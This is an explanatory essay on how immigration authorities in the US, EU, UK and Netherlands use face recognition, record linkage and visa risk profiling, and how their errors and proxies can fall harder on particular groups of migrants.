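False non-matches follow a different pattern and largely have a different cause. Grother and colleagues found that false non-match rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than 3. In the police photos, which officers had taken with standardised equipment, Black and white people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photos, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. An underexposed photo of a dark-skinned traveller loses detail that the software needs, and a fixed camera may photograph a very tall or short person at a bad angle. Better lighting and cameras can fix much of this, but not high false match rates, which occur even with excellent portraits.

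Some people never reach the comparison stage because the software rejects their photo. Starting in January 2023, asylum seekers in Mexico used CBP One, an app run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), to book appointments at the border. The app required a live photo of the applicant's face. In early 2023, aid groups and applicants told reporters that it repeatedly rejected photos of darker-skinned people, particularly Haitians and Africans, who then could not compete for the few appointments available. Underexposed photos may explain this, but the app also crashed often and many applicants had poor phones. Without failure rates by skin tone, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The Trump administration ended the appointments on 20 January 2025.

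Fingerprint scanners have similar difficulties because manual work, chemicals and old age wear down the ridges. The software then finds fewer minutiae, and a bricklayer's prints may not match his earlier ones. Asylum officers can mistake worn prints for fraud, because some applicants damage their fingertips to hide an earlier claim in another country.

Children's ridges are small and close together, and the distances between minutiae grow with the hand. In 2013 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded from prints taken a few years apart that fingerprint recognition could work for children aged 6 to 12 if the images were good. EU legislation has since lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting to six, from 12 for visa applicants and from 14 for asylum seekers. The asylum database keeps an applicant's prints for ten years, so an officer may compare a 15-year-old's fingers with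 prints taken at age six, a much longer gap than the study covered.

### The face recognition app of US immigration officers

ICE officers have used Mobile Fortify since May 2025. An officer photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the image to CBP's matching systems, which use technology from the Japanese company NEC. The results can include a name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order. According to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, an internal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document states that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

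DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list of the department's AI systems, describes the results of ICE's facial recognition app as "possible matches". But ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

That article is about a woman whom officers detained in Oregon in 2025. The app returned two different names for her, both wrong. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes a federal court opinion of 27 February 2026 that appears to discuss the same incident. The first search returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure whether it was her, and the second returned someone else. The judge noted that only fingerprinting would have provided certainty.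 He ordered ICE to stop arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer had first assessed whether the person was likely to escape, but he did not ban the app. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American driver and US citizen, reports another misidentification. On 7 January 2026 about a dozen agents surrounded his car at Minneapolis airport and demanded proof of citizenship. He told Mother Jones (2026) that the app identified him as someone called "Ali". The agents tried to scan him again, could not establish who he was and left. A video shows an officer scanning him, but his account is the only evidence for the wrong name, as DHS declined to comment.

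The app can also help the person being scanned. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* describes a man named Gutiérrez, whom agents detained in Chicago when he had no identification with him. A face scan convinced them that he "does got papers". A false non-match could have had serious consequences for him, because the scan was the only evidence he could offer on the spot.

These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate. Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by the time DHS publicly acknowledged it in January 2026. If one scan in a hundred had returned the wrong person, there would have been more than 1,000 misidentifications, most of which the public would never hear about. DHS has the records to calculate the error rate but had not published one by March 2026.

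ICE had also put the app into use before finishing basic safeguards. In January 2026, eight months after deployment, it was still working on pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal. Federal rules required agencies to stop using such high-impact systems in April if these steps were still missing, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that DHS generally filled in the gaps for its high-impact systems only in July.

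Use of such apps may spread well beyond ICE. Until December 2025, CBP offered a related app, Mobile Identify, to local police working on immigration enforcement. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to an app that checks immigration status. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that Britain's Immigration Enforcement has set rules for live face recognition, including accuracy thresholds and watchlist safeguards.

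### What small differences between groups settle

The industry replies that error rates can be tiny even when the ratios between them are large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example from the 2019 study in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These rates were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but the association stresses that none exceeded one in a thousand. It adds that the weakest algorithms in NIST's tests are less likely to be used in commercial products.

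This answer is reasonable for one-to-one checks but not for searches. With the same rates and only 1,000 records of people from the searched person's own group, the formula gives about a 10% chance of at least one false match for white men, 22% for Black men and 63% for Black women. A sensible operator would set a stricter threshold for searches, but would then need to measure the remaining gap between groups at that threshold.

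Some developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms for which Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false matches between groups, which is a better argument for the technology. Large racial gaps are therefore avoidable, and an agency that buys a worse algorithm is responsible for that choice. NEC has long ranked among the most accurate developers in NIST's tests, so there is no reason to assume that Mobile Fortify runs on poor software.

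Good results in NIST's tests do not establish how well the app performs on the street. NIST measures false matches with good frontal portraits, while an officer may photograph someone through a car window, in the dark or from the side. The operator also chooses the threshold and the databases, both of which change the error rate. Children were among the groups with raised false match rates in 2019, and Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* cites a lawsuit alleging that an agent scanned a 16-year-old who had said he was a citizen. A convincing field test would use the app's own photos and settings and report false matches and false non-matches for each group.

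Even if the error rate were the same for every racial group, officers would misidentify more people in the groups they scan more often. Suppose 1% of scans return the wrong person, regardless of the race of the person scanned. If officers scan 10,000 people in a Somali neighbourhood and 1,000 in a white neighbourhood of the same size, they will misidentify about 100 people in the first and 10 in the second. Gurmu and colleagues' argument that Black migrants encounter these systems disproportionately often is stronger than their claim about accuracy. A better algorithm would lower both numbers, but to close the gap between them, officers would have to change whom they scan.

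## How records from separate databases are joined

A fingerprint search can connect two records that give different names, but only if both contain fingerprints. An airline booking, a police tip or the details of a visa sponsor may contain little more than a name and a birth date. To use such records, software has to work out which ones belong to the same person, which statisticians call record linkage.

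### Weighing agreement and disagreement

The simplest rule links two records if they contain the same passport number. This rarely links records of different people, but it misses matches when someone has renewed their passport or a clerk has mistyped the number. Linkage software therefore usually compares names, birth dates, sex and nationality as well.

Agreement on a rare trait is better evidence than agreement on a common one. Two records with the same unusual surname probably belong together, whereas about half of all pairs of records agree on sex. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this idea into a general method in 1969. For each field, let m be the probability that two records of the same person agree, which typing errors and name changes keep below 100%. Let u be the probability that the records of two different people agree by chance. The field then adds a weight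 to the comparison:

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

The software adds up the weights and links the records if the total reaches a threshold. If the fields are independent, each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person. As in face matching, raising the threshold links fewer records of different people but leaves more records of the same person unlinked. Some systems use two thresholds and send pairs that score between them to a clerk.

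### A common name and a default birthday

Mohammad Ahmadi, a hypothetical Afghan asylum seeker, knows he was born in 1990 but not on which day. Officials often enter 1 January in such cases. They also convert his name from Persian script, and a clerk in Greece writes "Mohammad" while one in Germany writes "Muhammad".

The figures in the table are invented. The middle columns give the chance that a stranger shares a typical person's details, and the two right-hand columns give the chance that another Afghan man shares Mohammad's details. The birth date figure on the right assumes that one Afghan man in five has 1 January on file and that their birth years are spread evenly over 40 years.

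| Field | Agreement for the same person (m) | Chance agreement, typical person (u) | Weight | Chance agreement, Mohammad (u) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 50 | 5 |
| First name, in any spelling | 90% | 1 in 200 | 7 | 1 in 10 | 3 |
| Birth date | 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 14 | 1 in 200 | 8 |
| Total | | | 31 | | 16 |

Suppose the software uses the typical weights for everyone and links records that score at least 25. In a database of 5 million people, a typical person has about a 1 in 800 chance of sharing all three details with anyone else. If 200,000 of those people are Afghan men, Mohammad shares all three details with two of them on average (200,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/200). The software scores each of these matches at 31, so it joins Mohammad's record to both men's records.

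If the weights accounted for common names and default birthdays, these pairs would score only 16 points and the software would keep them apart. But Mohammad's own Greek and German records would also score 16, so the software would not link them either. His name and birth date do not contain enough information to distinguish him from his namesakes, so linking his records correctly requires a document number or a fingerprint.

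The two spellings cause the opposite error if the software compares names letter by letter. "Mohammad" and "Muhammad" then count as different, and the first name contributes −3 instead of 7. The total under the typical weights falls from 31 to 21, below the threshold, so Mohammad appears to be two people. An official who later discovers both records may suspect that he tried to hide his first asylum claim. Software can avoid this by treating known spelling variants as equal, but more strangers' names will then match his by chance.

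Other naming customs cause similar problems. About one in five South Koreans has the surname Kim. US visas use "FNU", for "first name unknown", when a passport contains only one name, so unrelated people can have the same placeholder recorded as their first name. These errors can occur without a field for race or any intention to treat a group differently.

### The EU's databases and the tools that connect them

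The EU is linking six large databases so that officials can search them with one query and join their records. It calls this interoperability. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the systems, expects the whole arrangement to reach full capacity by 2027. Most of it was running by late 2026.

| Part | What it holds or does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Police and border alerts, for example on people to arrest, refuse entry or watch | In use |
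| Visa Information System (VIS) | Short-stay visa applications | In use |
| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Entries, exits and overstays | In use |
| Eurodac | Data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants | New version in use since 12 June 2026 |
| ETIAS | Travel authorisations | Not in use |
| ECRIS-TCN | Information on which EU countries have convicted a non-EU national | In preparation in March 2026 |
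| Shared biometric matching service | Compares fingerprints and faces across databases | In use since May 2025 |
| European search portal | Sends one query to several databases | In use since 12 June 2026 |
| Common identity repository | Keeps names, birth dates and passport details in one file per person | In use since 12 June 2026 |
| Multiple-identity detector | Links records and marks contradictions | Under development in March 2026 |

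When an officer enters Ama's details, the search portal simultaneously queries the EU databases and those of Europol and Interpol, the European and international police organisations. It returns results only from the databases that the officer is allowed to use, and does not store the results.

Biometric searches go through the shared matching service, which should eventually hold around 400 million templates, according to Identity Week's *EU launches shared biometric matching service to boost security and migration management*. At that size, even a tiny false match rate can produce errors.

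The identity repository takes basic personal details from every database except SIS. If police find someone without a passport, they can search the repository to check whether any of these databases has a record of that person. In criminal investigations, the officer first sees only whether there is a hit and must then request access to the record itself.

The multiple-identity detector, which would link the records, is the least advanced part. Biometric Update's *eu-LISA positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026) described it as still under development in March. When eu-LISA announced the launch of the portal and the repository in *New Eurodac enters operation*, it did not list the detector among the working components. Before the detector can start, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, have to resolve the contradictions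 among existing records.

### Coloured links and the people behind them

The detector will use fixed rules instead of weights. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/333* (2023), two records contain the same identity data if they agree on the birth date, sex, at least one surname, at least one first name and at least one nationality. The data count as similar if they differ only through listed common errors and conversions, such as known transliterations, a swapped first name and surname, a single wrong character, a reversed day and month, or a birth date converted from another calendar. The two spellings of Mohammad would therefore count as similar. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/327* (2026) extended the rules to Eurodac, which holds records on many people with such names.

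*Multiple-identity detector*, a chapter of the EU's 2019 interoperability regulation, sets out four kinds of link.

| Link | Main reason for it | Who creates it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Same person, with a harmless explanation for any difference | Software if the identity data are the same or similar, otherwise an official | Lets a query return the linked data from both databases |
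| Yellow | Same fingerprints but a different identity, or the same identity but different fingerprints | Software | Requires an official to investigate |
| Green | Two different people | An official | Tells later users that the records belong to different people |
| Red | Unjustified use of several identities or of someone else's document | An official | Alerts the authorities responsible for both records |

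The authority whose new entry triggered a yellow link usually resolves it: the border authority for an Entry/Exit file, the visa authority for a visa application and the ETIAS offices for a travel authorisation. If the link involves a SIS alert on a person wanted for arrest or placed under discreet surveillance, the country that issued the alert resolves the link through its SIRENE Bureau, the national contact office for alerts.

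Suppose Ama marries after receiving her visa and travels on a new passport with her husband's surname. Her fingerprints match those in the visa database, but the surnames differ, so the software creates a yellow link. The border officer must begin the check in her presence, let her explain and take her explanation into account. The check should take place within 12 hours "where possible". If her marriage certificate satisfies the officer, the link turns white and she receives a written notice.

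Ama would have less protection if the contradiction came up during a visa application. The visa authority would have to assess it "without delay", but the chapter guarantees a chance to explain in person only for links that arise from Entry/Exit files. The authorities would normally tell her about a red link, although they can withhold this for security reasons or to protect an investigation.

The regulation forbids any legal consequence based solely on a red link, so an official has to look at the underlying data before refusing or detaining someone. But any authority with access to SIS or to one of the databases connected to the repository can see that a red link exists and which databases it involves. Officers who can see the link but can't open the records have a strong reason to suspect the person but can't check whether the suspicion is justified.

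A false biometric match can produce an automatic white link, which no official checks. If a false match joined Ama's record to a Finnish woman's, their names would differ, so the link would be yellow and an official would examine it. But a stranger who falsely matched Mohammad could easily be another Ahmadi born on 1 January, and the software would then create a white link. This should be rare with ten clear fingerprints. It is more likely with faces, because false matches are most common between people from the same region, who are also more likely to share names.

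### The case for linking

Officials want these links mainly because people can easily use several identities when databases are separate. If a man deported from Germany applied for a Dutch visa under a new name, a shared fingerprint search would find him where a search by name alone would not. eu-LISA also expects the system to speed up checks and help officials detect irregular migrants.

Linking can also help honest travellers. If another Mohammad Ahmadi is wanted for robbery, the one in our example may face the same questions at every border. Once an official has established that they are different people, a green link would let the next officer see this immediately. The Commission's rules on similar data are also meant to spare travellers and officials unnecessary checks, by limiting the number of yellow links.

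These benefits are plausible, but no figures show how large they are. eu-LISA's account of the system does not estimate how many identity frauds now go undetected or how many honest travellers get into difficulty because of a namesake. Once the detector is running, the share of yellow links that officials turn white, green or red would be a good measure of its value. The Commission already requires the repository to log these colour changes, though it must delete the logs after a year.

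### Britain's merged identities

Britain has already had a large linking failure. The Home Office handles immigration and asylum cases in a system called Atlas, which had more than 30,000 users in 2022. The Guardian article *More than 76,000 migrants affected by Home Office database fiasco* (Dyer, Taylor and Syal, March 2024) used leaked internal documents to show that the department's records contained "merged identities", which combined the biographical and biometric details of two or more people, often strangers.

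Many later accounts, including Kapadia's *Immigration AI in 2025* (2025), repeat the figure of 76,000 and attribute the fault to Atlas, the program that caseworkers see. According to the original report, the mistakes were in an underlying database, the Person Centric Data Platform. A Home Office minister made the same distinction in a written answer, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems* (2024), and said that this was "not an issue with Atlas". That is technically correct, but a caseworker who opens Atlas may still find a stranger's photograph in someone's record.

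The Guardian's figure counts people, while the government's figure of around 46,000 counts records. Digital Watch's *UK immigration database error impacts thousands* reports that a Home Office tool had flagged more than 38,000 merged identities. Each contains data from at least two people, so the Guardian probably doubled 38,000 to get 76,000. By the same reasoning, 46,000 merged records would affect at least 92,000 people.

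The Home Office said the problem affected only about 0.02% of records. If 46,000 records are 0.02% of the total, the platform holds roughly 230 million, more than three times the population of Britain, so many of them must belong to people who no longer deal with the department. The percentage would be higher among people who currently need to prove their status. For them, a merged record could delay an application, produce a faulty identity card or make it hard to prove their right to work or rent.

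The cause of the errors is not entirely clear. Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2024) records a question from a member of parliament about merged identities created in an "Identity Document Linking change". This suggests that new rules for connecting documents to people caused at least some of the errors by joining records on too little evidence. The published figures do not break the merged records down by nationality or name, so they cannot show whether people with common names were affected more.

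By May 2024 the Home Office had dealt with more than 13,000 of the 46,000 records. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation after the Guardian's report, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country’s troubled immigration IT systems*. The Home Office has since become more dependent on Atlas. In *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025), it announced that it had moved all its immigration and asylum casework to Atlas and shut down the old system.

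### How one bad entry becomes several hits

The British failure involved joining records that belonged to different people. A correct link can also do harm if one of the records should not exist or contains a false claim.

Suppose border police at Amsterdam airport single Ama out because she is Black. An officer wrongly suspects that her passport is forged, notes this in a police database and lets her go. A white traveller with an identical passport would have no such entry, because the police would not have stopped her. When Ama next applies for a Dutch visa, the analysis database finds the police record and produces a hit. The visa officer cannot open the record and so cannot tell that the suspicion began with an unlawful stop.

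If the officer then refuses the visa, the refusal goes into the shared visa database. A French consulate that later finds both the police entry and the Dutch refusal may mistake them for two independent warnings, although the second exists only because of the first. Deleting the police entry would not undo the refusal. Ama would have to get each authority to correct its own record, and she may not know which authorities hold one.

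The same can happen without any racial motive. A consulate might refuse a visa because a pay slip was missing, and years later another official may see only the word "refused". Databases preserve the outcome of a decision much better than its circumstances. Each transfer to another authority also makes it harder to ask the person who made the entry what it meant.

A query across several databases shows these existing errors to officials who would otherwise never have seen the old entries. It can also expose some mistakes, for example when a correct birth date in one database contradicts a wrong one in another. This works best for facts that someone can check against a document, while an officer's unfounded suspicion usually has no second record to contradict it.

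### Sharing records and risk warnings with the United States

The European Union and the United States are negotiating an agreement to exchange such entries. The United States requires an Enhanced Border Security Partnership from countries that want to keep visa-free travel for their citizens. On 1 May 2026 the civil liberties group Statewatch published a leaked draft of the framework agreement, dated 16 April. Lund and Berthélémy (2026) analysed the draft for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that opposes the agreement.

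Under the April draft, US authorities could query the national databases of an EU country when they had "reason to believe" that a traveller posed a risk to public security or public order. That reason could come from a risk assessment or a pattern in earlier data, so an American score could trigger a search of European records. The traveller would need some connection with the country, such as citizenship, residence or a previous stay. Ama's visit to Rotterdam would be enough if she later applied for a US visa, even though the agreement is meant to preserve visa-free travel, which Ghanaians do not have.

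The exchange would have up to three steps:

- The US authority sends a name, birth date, document number or fingerprint. If there is a match, the European country confirms it in near real time and supplies personal details and any available photograph.
- If its bilateral agreement with the United States allows this, the European country also sends "indications of risk", such as convictions or immigration violations. It must do so in near real time when the traveller is at the border, and without delay for visa and ESTA applications.
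- The United States can ask for more information, which the European country may release only after an official has checked that the conditions are met.

Lund and Berthélémy's most convincing objection is that, in the second step, an official cannot seriously examine an old police file in near real time, so the response at the border would in practice be automatic. They argue that police databases often contain hearsay and unverifiable claims, and that a flawed warning could lead US officers to detain a traveller. The careful human check would come only in the third step, after the warning had arrived. The draft also allowed decisions with serious consequences to rest on automated processing alone if domestic law permitted it.

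The agreement covers only national databases, not the central EU ones. Lund and Berthélémy point out that data from an EU system could still be shared if a country had copied them into its own immigration files. The US Department of Homeland Security could keep the data for up to 75 years.

The Commission says the agreement contains data protection safeguards in line with EU law. European authorities could also query American records about people travelling to the EU. The draft capped the number of people each side could screen, although Lund and Berthélémy think the cap reflects technical capacity more than concern for privacy.

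In *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026), Statewatch published a second revised draft of the agreement on 24 August and found no major changes. On 10 September the Commission formally proposed that the EU sign and conclude the agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, still had to approve the signing, and the European Parliament had to give its consent. Even then, no data would be exchanged under the framework until individual EU countries had concluded their own agreements with the United States, specifying which of their databases it could search.

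## How a score is built from rules and profiles

Once an authority has joined its records, it needs rules for turning them into a score. The Dutch foreign ministry has explained much of its rules, and SigmaRed's *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), a confidential audit that later became public, supplies the most important numbers. The ministry hired SigmaRed, a company, to test its visa algorithm for bias. These documents are enough to follow Ama's application through most of the calculation.

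### What goes into the Dutch algorithm

The algorithm uses Ama's form, data about her sister as sponsor, and records from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' partners in migration, policing and labour inspection. According to the ministry's factsheet for applicants, the sponsor data include any earlier visa applications involving the sponsor. If Ama's sister once invited a friend who overstayed, this could produce a hit on Ama's application, even if Ama never met the friend.

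The partners' records can show asylum claims, forged papers, overstays and refusals of entry at the border. The ministry also checks the sanctions lists of the EU and the United Nations. These entries vary greatly in seriousness. Using a forged passport is an offence, whereas anyone may apply for asylum. Asylum claims are still relevant to a visa officer, who has to judge whether a visitor will leave on time, but if they count as hits, war or persecution in a country makes its nationals look riskier.

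The ministry uses the same records in two ways. The friend's overstay can count against the friend and perhaps the sister, and it also enters the statistics about people who resemble the friend. The profiles come from these statistics.

### How past applications become a profile

A profile needs at least three of the seven traits that the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken allows, and it must mix personal traits with details of the application. In the ministry's example, it could not build a profile from age, sex and nationality alone, because all three describe the person, but it could combine nationality and sex with the purpose of travel.

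The ministry builds its profiles from five years of short-stay visa applications by adults. The applications that SigmaRed analysed contained 138 nationalities, 89 places of application, 20 purposes of travel, 36 occupations, 9 marital statuses, 5 age groups and 2 sexes. These values can form nearly 800 million combinations of all seven traits, almost all of which would be empty. A group needs at least 200 applications to qualify, so profiles have to be fairly broad, and people from countries with very few applicants cannot match a profile that includes their nationality.

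For each group that is large enough, the algorithm uses the refusal rate, which is the share of applications that officers refused, and the hit rate, which is roughly the share with a match in the partners' records. SigmaRed gives the thresholds that determine what happens next.

| Hit rate | Refusal rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Below 5% | Low-risk profile |
| 0.25% to 0.5% | Below 2.5% | Low-risk profile |
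| 1% to 5% | Above 16% | High-risk profile |
| Above 5% | Any | High-risk profile |
| Any other combination | | No profile |

The ministry calls the low-risk groups "opportunity" profiles. In practice it merges the two low-risk rows into one category and the two high-risk rows into another, so an applicant from a group with a 30% hit rate matches the same kind of profile as one from a group with a 1.5% hit rate.

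Refusals alone never make a group high-risk. If officers refused 40% of a group but only 0.9% had hits, the group would get no profile. A group with a hit rate of 6% would get a high-risk profile even if officers had approved every application. This gives some protection against officers who refuse too readily, since their refusals count against a group only if the partners' records also contain enough hits. But for groups with a hit rate between 1% and 5%, the officers' past refusals determine whether the group gets a high-risk profile.

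### How a group crosses the threshold

Suppose the database holds 1,000 applications from unmarried Ghanaians on family visits. Officers refused 155 of them and 20 had hits, so the refusal rate is 15.5% and the hit rate is 2%. The refusal rate is slightly too low for a high-risk profile, and both rates are too high for a low-risk one, so the group gets no profile. There is also no record about Ama or her sister, so Ama gets the regular track.

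A month later, the oldest month of data drops out and a new one comes in. Suppose each month contains 17 applications from this group. Officers refused one of the 17 in the old month but seven in the new month, because a new manager in Accra insists on original bank statements. The group now has 161 refusals (155 − 1 + 7), and its refusal rate is 16.1%. If the hit rate stays at 2%, the algorithm creates a high-risk profile.

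If Ama submits her form now, she matches that profile and her application goes to the intensive track. Nothing in her life has changed, and Ghanaian visitors have not overstayed more often than before. The seven refusals will remain in the data for five years. If the intensive track makes officers more likely to refuse, the algorithm will have helped produce refusals that support its own profile.

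The long data window can also make the algorithm underestimate risk. SigmaRed calculates that only about 3.3% of the data changes each month, since one month out of 60 leaves and another arrives. If a crisis abroad suddenly led many more visitors from one country to overstay, the algorithm could keep rating them as low-risk for a long time. SigmaRed recommends an alert for such sudden shifts.

Small groups can also cross a threshold by chance. In a group of exactly 200 applications, 3 hits and 33 refusals over five years are enough for a high-risk profile. A group with a long-run hit rate of 0.8%, which is below the threshold, would still have three or more hits in about 22% of random samples of 200 applications. The minimum of 200 excludes the least reliable statistics, but it is low for measuring events that happen once in a hundred applications.

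### Two reported profiles

Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling* gives two examples of real high-risk profiles. One covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, Suriname's capital. The other covered unmarried Nepalese men aged around 35 to 40 who applied for a tourist visa.

The Surinamese profile shows how little the ministry's mixing rule can achieve. The ministry says it cannot build a profile from nationality, sex and age alone, but adding the place of application makes the combination permissible. Most people who live in Suriname would presumably apply in the capital anyway, so this fourth trait excludes hardly anyone, and the result is very close to a profile based on the other three.

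The Nepalese profile is narrower because it also depends on marital status and purpose of travel. Its reported age range does not fit the groups in SigmaRed's data, where 26 to 40 is a single group. Either the ministry had changed its age groups by the time of the audit or the reported range is only approximate.

It is hard to find out which other groups have a profile. The most common nationality and place of application are blacked out in the public copy of the audit, and the code is not yet public, according to the ministry's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

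The ministry defends its use of nationality in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. It calls nationality an essential factor because EU law uses it to determine who needs a visa, and adds that nationality can be connected with the risk of illegal migration or threats to public order. The first argument is a reason for officers to know an applicant's nationality, but not to examine applicants of some nationalities more closely than others, since all visa applicants come from countries whose nationals need a visa. The second argument is more relevant, but whether it is enough to make the practice lawful is a separate question.

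The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs still lists the system as "in use" in the register. An inventory by the ministry (2025) found no high-risk AI systems and one "impactful" algorithm, which its consular and visa directorate had already published in 2023. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *D66-rechters bemoeien zich er weer mee* (2026), an article on a partisan website hostile to the judges involved, reported in August that the judges had demanded disclosure of the algorithms the ministry uses to filter risky visa applications.

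### From hits to a track

A record about the applicant, sponsor or employer always counts more than a profile toward the score that determines the track. The ministry's public descriptions do not give the number of points for each kind of match.

The factsheet uses a fictional applicant called Fred to show that an applicant's own record matters more than the good behaviour of similar people. Fred matches a favourable profile, because many people like him have applied without problems, but he overstayed his last visa. The officer calls him for an interview, accepts his explanation and grants the visa.

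Ama has never applied before, so she may have no record to outweigh her profile. If neither she nor her sister has one, the profile alone can determine the track. First-time applicants are therefore the most exposed to group statistics.

Only a small share of applications goes to the intensive track. The regular track is for people about whom the database has neither a record nor a profile. In SigmaRed's data, about 99.5% of regular-track applications had no profile, which largely confirms this. The remaining 0.5% may have had a favourable match and an unfavourable one that balanced out.

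The median processing time was 6 days on the fast track, 7 on the regular track and 13 on the intensive track. An applicant without any history therefore typically waits only a day longer than a favoured one, while an intensive case takes about twice as long. Lighthouse Reports found that some applicants wait for months, which is compatible with these medians because half of all intensive cases take longer than 13 days.

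### How ETIAS would turn statistics into a flag

The EU's planned travel authorisation, ETIAS, would apply similar reasoning to people who need no visa, such as Ama's Canadian cousin Kofi. Article 33 of the ETIAS regulation, in the chapter *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, describes the screening rules as an algorithm for profiling. It divides the work among several authorities:

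1. The Entry/Exit System and ETIAS itself produce statistics on groups with "abnormal" rates of overstaying, refusals at the border or refused travel authorisations. They also look for correlations between answers on the application form and later overstays or refusals. National governments add their own evidence, including information about security threats, and health bodies report disease outbreaks.
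2. The European Commission uses this material to define risks to security, risks of illegal immigration and epidemic risks in general terms. It then sets out specific risks in a second legal act and must review them at least every six months.
3. Frontex's ETIAS Central Unit translates the specific risks into risk indicators after consulting a screening board.
4. Software compares every application with the indicators. It also searches police and migration databases and the ETIAS watchlist. If there is no hit anywhere, the traveller automatically receives an authorisation.
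5. If there is a hit, the Central Unit verifies it. Officials in the responsible country then examine the application and decide whether to grant or refuse the authorisation.

Suppose the statistics show that young Canadians who work in restaurants overstay unusually often. The Commission lists this as a specific risk, and Frontex creates an indicator for Canadian nationals aged 18 to 29 who live in Toronto and work in catering. Kofi is a 28-year-old cook who has never overstayed, but he matches the indicator, so he gets a hit and has to wait for officials to review his application. His flatmate, a teacher of the same age who has never overstayed either, gets an authorisation automatically.

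Article 33 sets no numerical threshold for "abnormal". If 0.5% of all visitors overstayed and 2% of young Canadian restaurant workers did, the workers' rate would be four times the average, but 98 out of 100 would still leave on time. The Dutch thresholds are open to criticism, but they are at least visible.

The first step also depends on data that are only now becoming available. A Commission decision of November 2021 defined the general risks (Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska, 2022, *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The Entry/Exit System started almost four years later, so the decision cannot have drawn on its overstay figures. Early differences between groups in those figures could partly reflect how reliably different border posts record exits.

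Outsiders may never see the indicators. The legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund points out in Verfassungsblog's *Frontex and ‘Algorithmic Discretion’ (Part I)* (2022) that Frontex's indicators, unlike the Commission's list of risks, do not have to appear in an accessible legal act. When she and other academics asked Frontex and eu-LISA how the algorithm would work, the agencies refused access to documents, citing public security and the need to protect ongoing decision-making.

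Musco Eklund calls the result "algorithmic discretion", because the regulation leaves the choices that matter most for individual travellers to the design of the algorithm. Frontex could reply that publishing the indicators would help people evade them, which is a reasonable argument for a specific terrorist threat but a weaker one for overstaying. Kofi cannot easily change his nationality or age, and lying about his job would be risky because officials could check it.

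### What an ETIAS indicator may contain

The regulation lets Frontex combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation, but it forbids indicators based on information "revealing" a person's race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, property and several other characteristics. The permitted traits can strongly hint at the forbidden ones.

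| Permitted trait | Forbidden information it can suggest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Ethnic origin, language | Most Japanese nationals are ethnically Japanese and speak Japanese |
| Country and city of residence | Race, ethnic origin | About 80% of Detroit's residents are African American |
| Level of education | Social origin | People with wealthy parents are more likely to have a degree |
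| Occupation | Social origin, property | A surgeon probably owns more than a cleaner |

An indicator may not be based solely on age or sex, but there is no such explicit restriction for nationality. Article 33 also lacks the Dutch requirement to add a detail about the trip, so Frontex could apparently combine nationality, sex and age if the indicator was "targeted and proportionate".

The ban's effect depends on how broadly "revealing" is read. If it covers only information that directly states someone's race, the ban has little effect, because race is not among the traits that indicators may use. Extending it to everything from which an official could guess a person's race or social origin would exclude most of the traits that the previous paragraph of the same article permits. The sensible reading is between these two. An indicator should be unlawful if it works mainly as a substitute for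 a forbidden trait, but someone then has to determine when it does.

The EU created an advisory body that carries out regular appraisals and makes recommendations to the ETIAS screening board. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, its members are Frontex's fundamental rights officer and representatives of Frontex's consultative forum, the EU's fundamental rights agency and two European data protection bodies.

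The board addressed proxies in Frontex's *Guidance note 1*, on the risk of discrimination in the screening rules. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) reports that the note treats nationality, country of residence and city of residence as possible proxies for colour, race or ethnic origin. The Detroit figure in the table is the board's example. An indicator for people from Detroit could expose Black Americans to more scrutiny even if nobody recorded their race.

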